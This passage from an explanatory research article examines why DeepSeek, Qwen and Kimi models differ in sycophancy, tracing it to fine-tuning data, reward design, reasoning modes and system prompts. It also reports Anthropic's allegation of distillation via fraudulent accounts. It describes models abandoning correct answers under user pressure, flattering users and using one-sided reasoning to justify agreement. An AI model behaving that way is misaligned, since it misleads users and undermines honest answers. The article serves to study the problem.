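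OpenAI's tests also failed to catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt the model's behavior was "slightly" off. The release process had no test for sycophancy. Alibaba's published tests of Qwen3 have a similar gap.

### Comparisons within model families

Comparing two models from the same developer removes some, but never all, of the differences between companies. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models held a position while a user objected for up to five turns. The models included DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5 models before and after chat training.

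| Comparison | Result | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained and chat versions | Kept its position after one objection in 71% and 15% of cases | Example answers, preference training and the form of the prompt |
| Qwen2.5-72B, pretrained and chat versions | Kept its position in 89% and 100% of cases | The same |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, in debates | Held out for an average of 4.16 and 4.85 turns | Example answers, reasoning before each reply, and far more training on checkable problems |
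| DeepSeek-V3 and R1, on false premises | Held out for 2.88 and 3.21 turns | The same |

Chat training made the small Qwen model give in far more often and the large one slightly less often. It improved all three sizes of Qwen2.5 on questions with false premises but made them worse at challenging stereotypes. A reward that only trained models to agree should have had a more uniform effect.

R1 was firmer than V3 in every setting, although both started from V3-Base and had some preference training. R1's long training on checkable problems may have helped. But OpenAI's o3-mini was also firmer than GPT-4o, so the advantage may come from reasoning before answering, regardless of the reward used in training.

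Qwen3 allows a cleaner comparison because the same weights can answer with or without thinking. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) describes how turning thinking off places an empty reasoning section at the start of the reply. If one mode defers to users more than the other, different pretraining data can't be the cause, but the separate example answers used to train each mode could be, as could the reasoning itself. In Alibaba's own test of false premises, thinking made little difference to the final Qwen3-32B's results.

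Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen-Plus with reasoning on and off in *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*. They used 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese web searches, with and without a sentence stating the user's belief. Without reasoning, a user's wrong belief turned 12.1% of DeepSeek's correct answers into wrong ones and another 18.4% into "uncertain". Reasoning made DeepSeek switch from right to wrong less often, but Qwen more often. With reasoning on, Qwen adopted the user's wrong belief 56.1% of the time when it had been uncertain.

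The same weights can therefore produce quite different rates of deference depending on a setting. Reasoning may also hide deference. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final decisions, but that models sometimes used faulty calculations or one-sided arguments to justify agreeing.

The results covered here don't compare the Kimi releases under the same conditions. Spiral-Bench and the psychosis investigation tested K2, while *FIGS* (2026), another test of long conversations, included K3. A comparison would be interesting because Moonshot published K2's rules against compliments and later described different judges for K2.5. But Moonshot also gave K2.5 more pretraining and new example answers, and built K3 by distilling nine experts, so even a large change in flattery between K2 and K3 could have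 several causes.

### Example answers and pretraining

Yang and colleagues make the best case that rewards get too much of the blame. They tested models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and in their final form. The figures are sycophancy scores in percent:

| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
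| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Gives up a correct answer | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Gives up a correct answer | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Agrees with an opinion | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Agrees with an opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
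| Social sycophancy | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social sycophancy | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social sycophancy | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Social sycophancy, the closest of the three types to flattery, rose by 27 to 35 points during fine-tuning. Preference training then raised it in only one of the three models. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of all nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The researchers also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. For every model, the four datasets that triggered it most strongly came from fine-tuning.

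By this account, K2 may avoid flattery mainly because Moonshot filtered its example answers well, and DeepSeek-V3 may express approval of users because its example answers did. Yang and colleagues argue that developers' choice of training data may then be more responsible for flattery than users' preferences are.

This result may not apply to the Chinese models, however. The open models it is based on learned from fixed pairs of better and worse answers. DeepSeek and Moonshot had their models write new answers and scored those, which gives a model many chances to learn which answers a judge scores highly. DeepSeek also trained V3.2 on such scores for much longer than it had trained R1.

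Fine-tuning examples can carry the effects of earlier rewards. If a reward had led K1.5 to flatter users before it wrote examples for K2, someone studying K2's training would trace the habit to the examples rather than to that reward.

Some deference starts even earlier, in pretraining. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 model versions from five training lines, including Qwen2.5-7B. Every pretrained model moved towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from an unreliable source. The tendency to give up an answer after the user objected was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every version with later training.

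Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 model versions from 30 training lines and found both kinds of yielding before post-training in most of them. The conflict with Yao and colleagues' results may come from the difference in method. Yao and colleagues let the model choose its own answer to a factual question before the user objected, whereas Huang and Cai wrote the model's first verdict on a moral question. A model may abandon a verdict more readily when it didn't reach that verdict itself.

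In OLMo 3, yielding rose sharply when the developers added instruction-style data late in pretraining. Post-training raised or lowered the average only modestly, but it largely determined which questions a model gave in on. For one version of OLMo 3, the questions the fine-tuned model gave in on predicted about half of the final pattern, and those the model gave in on after preference training predicted 92%. Two models with the same average score can therefore give in on different questions, and post-training may matter more than the averages suggest.

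### Claude as an alleged teacher and grader

Some of the Chinese companies may also have learned from a competitor's model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract the abilities of its model Claude, through a total of more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic doesn't name Alibaba.

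Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude, including some in which Claude graded answers against rubrics and so served as a reward model. It also alleges that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which could provide examples of reasoning traces.

Anthropic attributes more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, mainly about reasoning with tools, coding, data analysis and computer vision. It says Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Nothing in that description suggests that Moonshot used Claude to judge compliments or everyday conversation.

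These remain allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from industry partners, but its post doesn't include the underlying records or any reply from the companies. Anthropic competes with all three and uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the accusations for Fortune, treats them as part of a long debate over what counts as fraud and what is standard industry practice.

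If Anthropic's account is accurate, even part of the 150,000 exchanges could have been enough to train a reward model, since DeepSeek trained R1's helpfulness model on only 66,000 pairs of answers. A reward would still have shaped DeepSeek's model, but it would have partly reflected Claude's preferences. Anthropic doesn't identify the DeepSeek models that benefited, so the allegation can't explain any particular model's scores.

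### System prompts and unpublished preferences

System prompts can change how sycophantic a model is without any training. Hong and colleagues found that V3 challenged stereotypes for an average of 1.99 turns with an ordinary system prompt, and 4.25 turns when told to answer as a person called Andrew and to avoid sycophancy. That increase is about three times the difference between V3 and R1 with the ordinary prompt. But the same instruction made V3 slightly worse at resisting false premises.

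*FIGS* tested a prompt that told models to stick to the facts. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight models, but every model except K3 became significantly worse at giving support when the user deserved it. OpenAI also changed the system prompt when GPT-4o became too flattering, before it withdrew the update, and its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* listed better system prompts among the planned fixes.

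Prompts are a good explanation for why a model behaves differently on a company's website than through its API. They explain less of the gap between two models tested with the same prompt, though models can respond differently to the same prompt.

Unpublished preference data would also be a reward explanation, but outsiders can't check it against the published designs. Even if the data were published, a search for flattering examples could miss the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that preference training could increase agreement even when the data had nothing to do with agreement. Removing more than 70% of one large preference dataset left the effect unchanged.

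### How a reward amplifies an existing habit

Fine-tuning and rewards can both be responsible, because a reward works on answers that the model already tends to give. Suppose training includes a penalty with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the starting model. If the reward favors a flattering answer over a plain one by $\Delta r$, then the policy with the best total score has

$$\text{new odds of flattery} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

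With $\Delta r = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of a flattering answer are multiplied by about 7.4. A model that flattered in 50% of its answers before training would do so in 88% afterward, one that started at 5% would reach 28%, and one that started at 0.1% would stay below 1%. Two companies could therefore use the same reward and get very different assistants because their example answers differed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise attributes the amplification of sycophancy to a learned reward that favors agreement. It proposes a correction that stops agreement from rising while changing the trained policy as little as possible.

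The best evidence for a reward explanation comes from experiments in which changing the reward made models more or less sycophantic, spread a single word through almost every story, or made medical answers four times as long. OpenAI's account suggests that something similar can happen in a commercial model. R1's scores on everyday requests also jumped in its last stage of reinforcement learning, which ended with preference training.

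However, the experiments mostly used small models and extreme or deliberately simple rewards. In the open models with a full record of training, most flattery was already present before preference training. V3, Qwen3 and K2 have no such public record. Their published rewards predict some of their habits, but those habits could also depend on how carefully their developers chose example answers.

The evidence that reward design explains the differences is stronger for length than for flattery. Moonshot's Toggle reward shortened the outputs of K2 Thinking, so the link between reward and length doesn't depend on comparing models from different companies. Moonshot has published no similar test for flattery.
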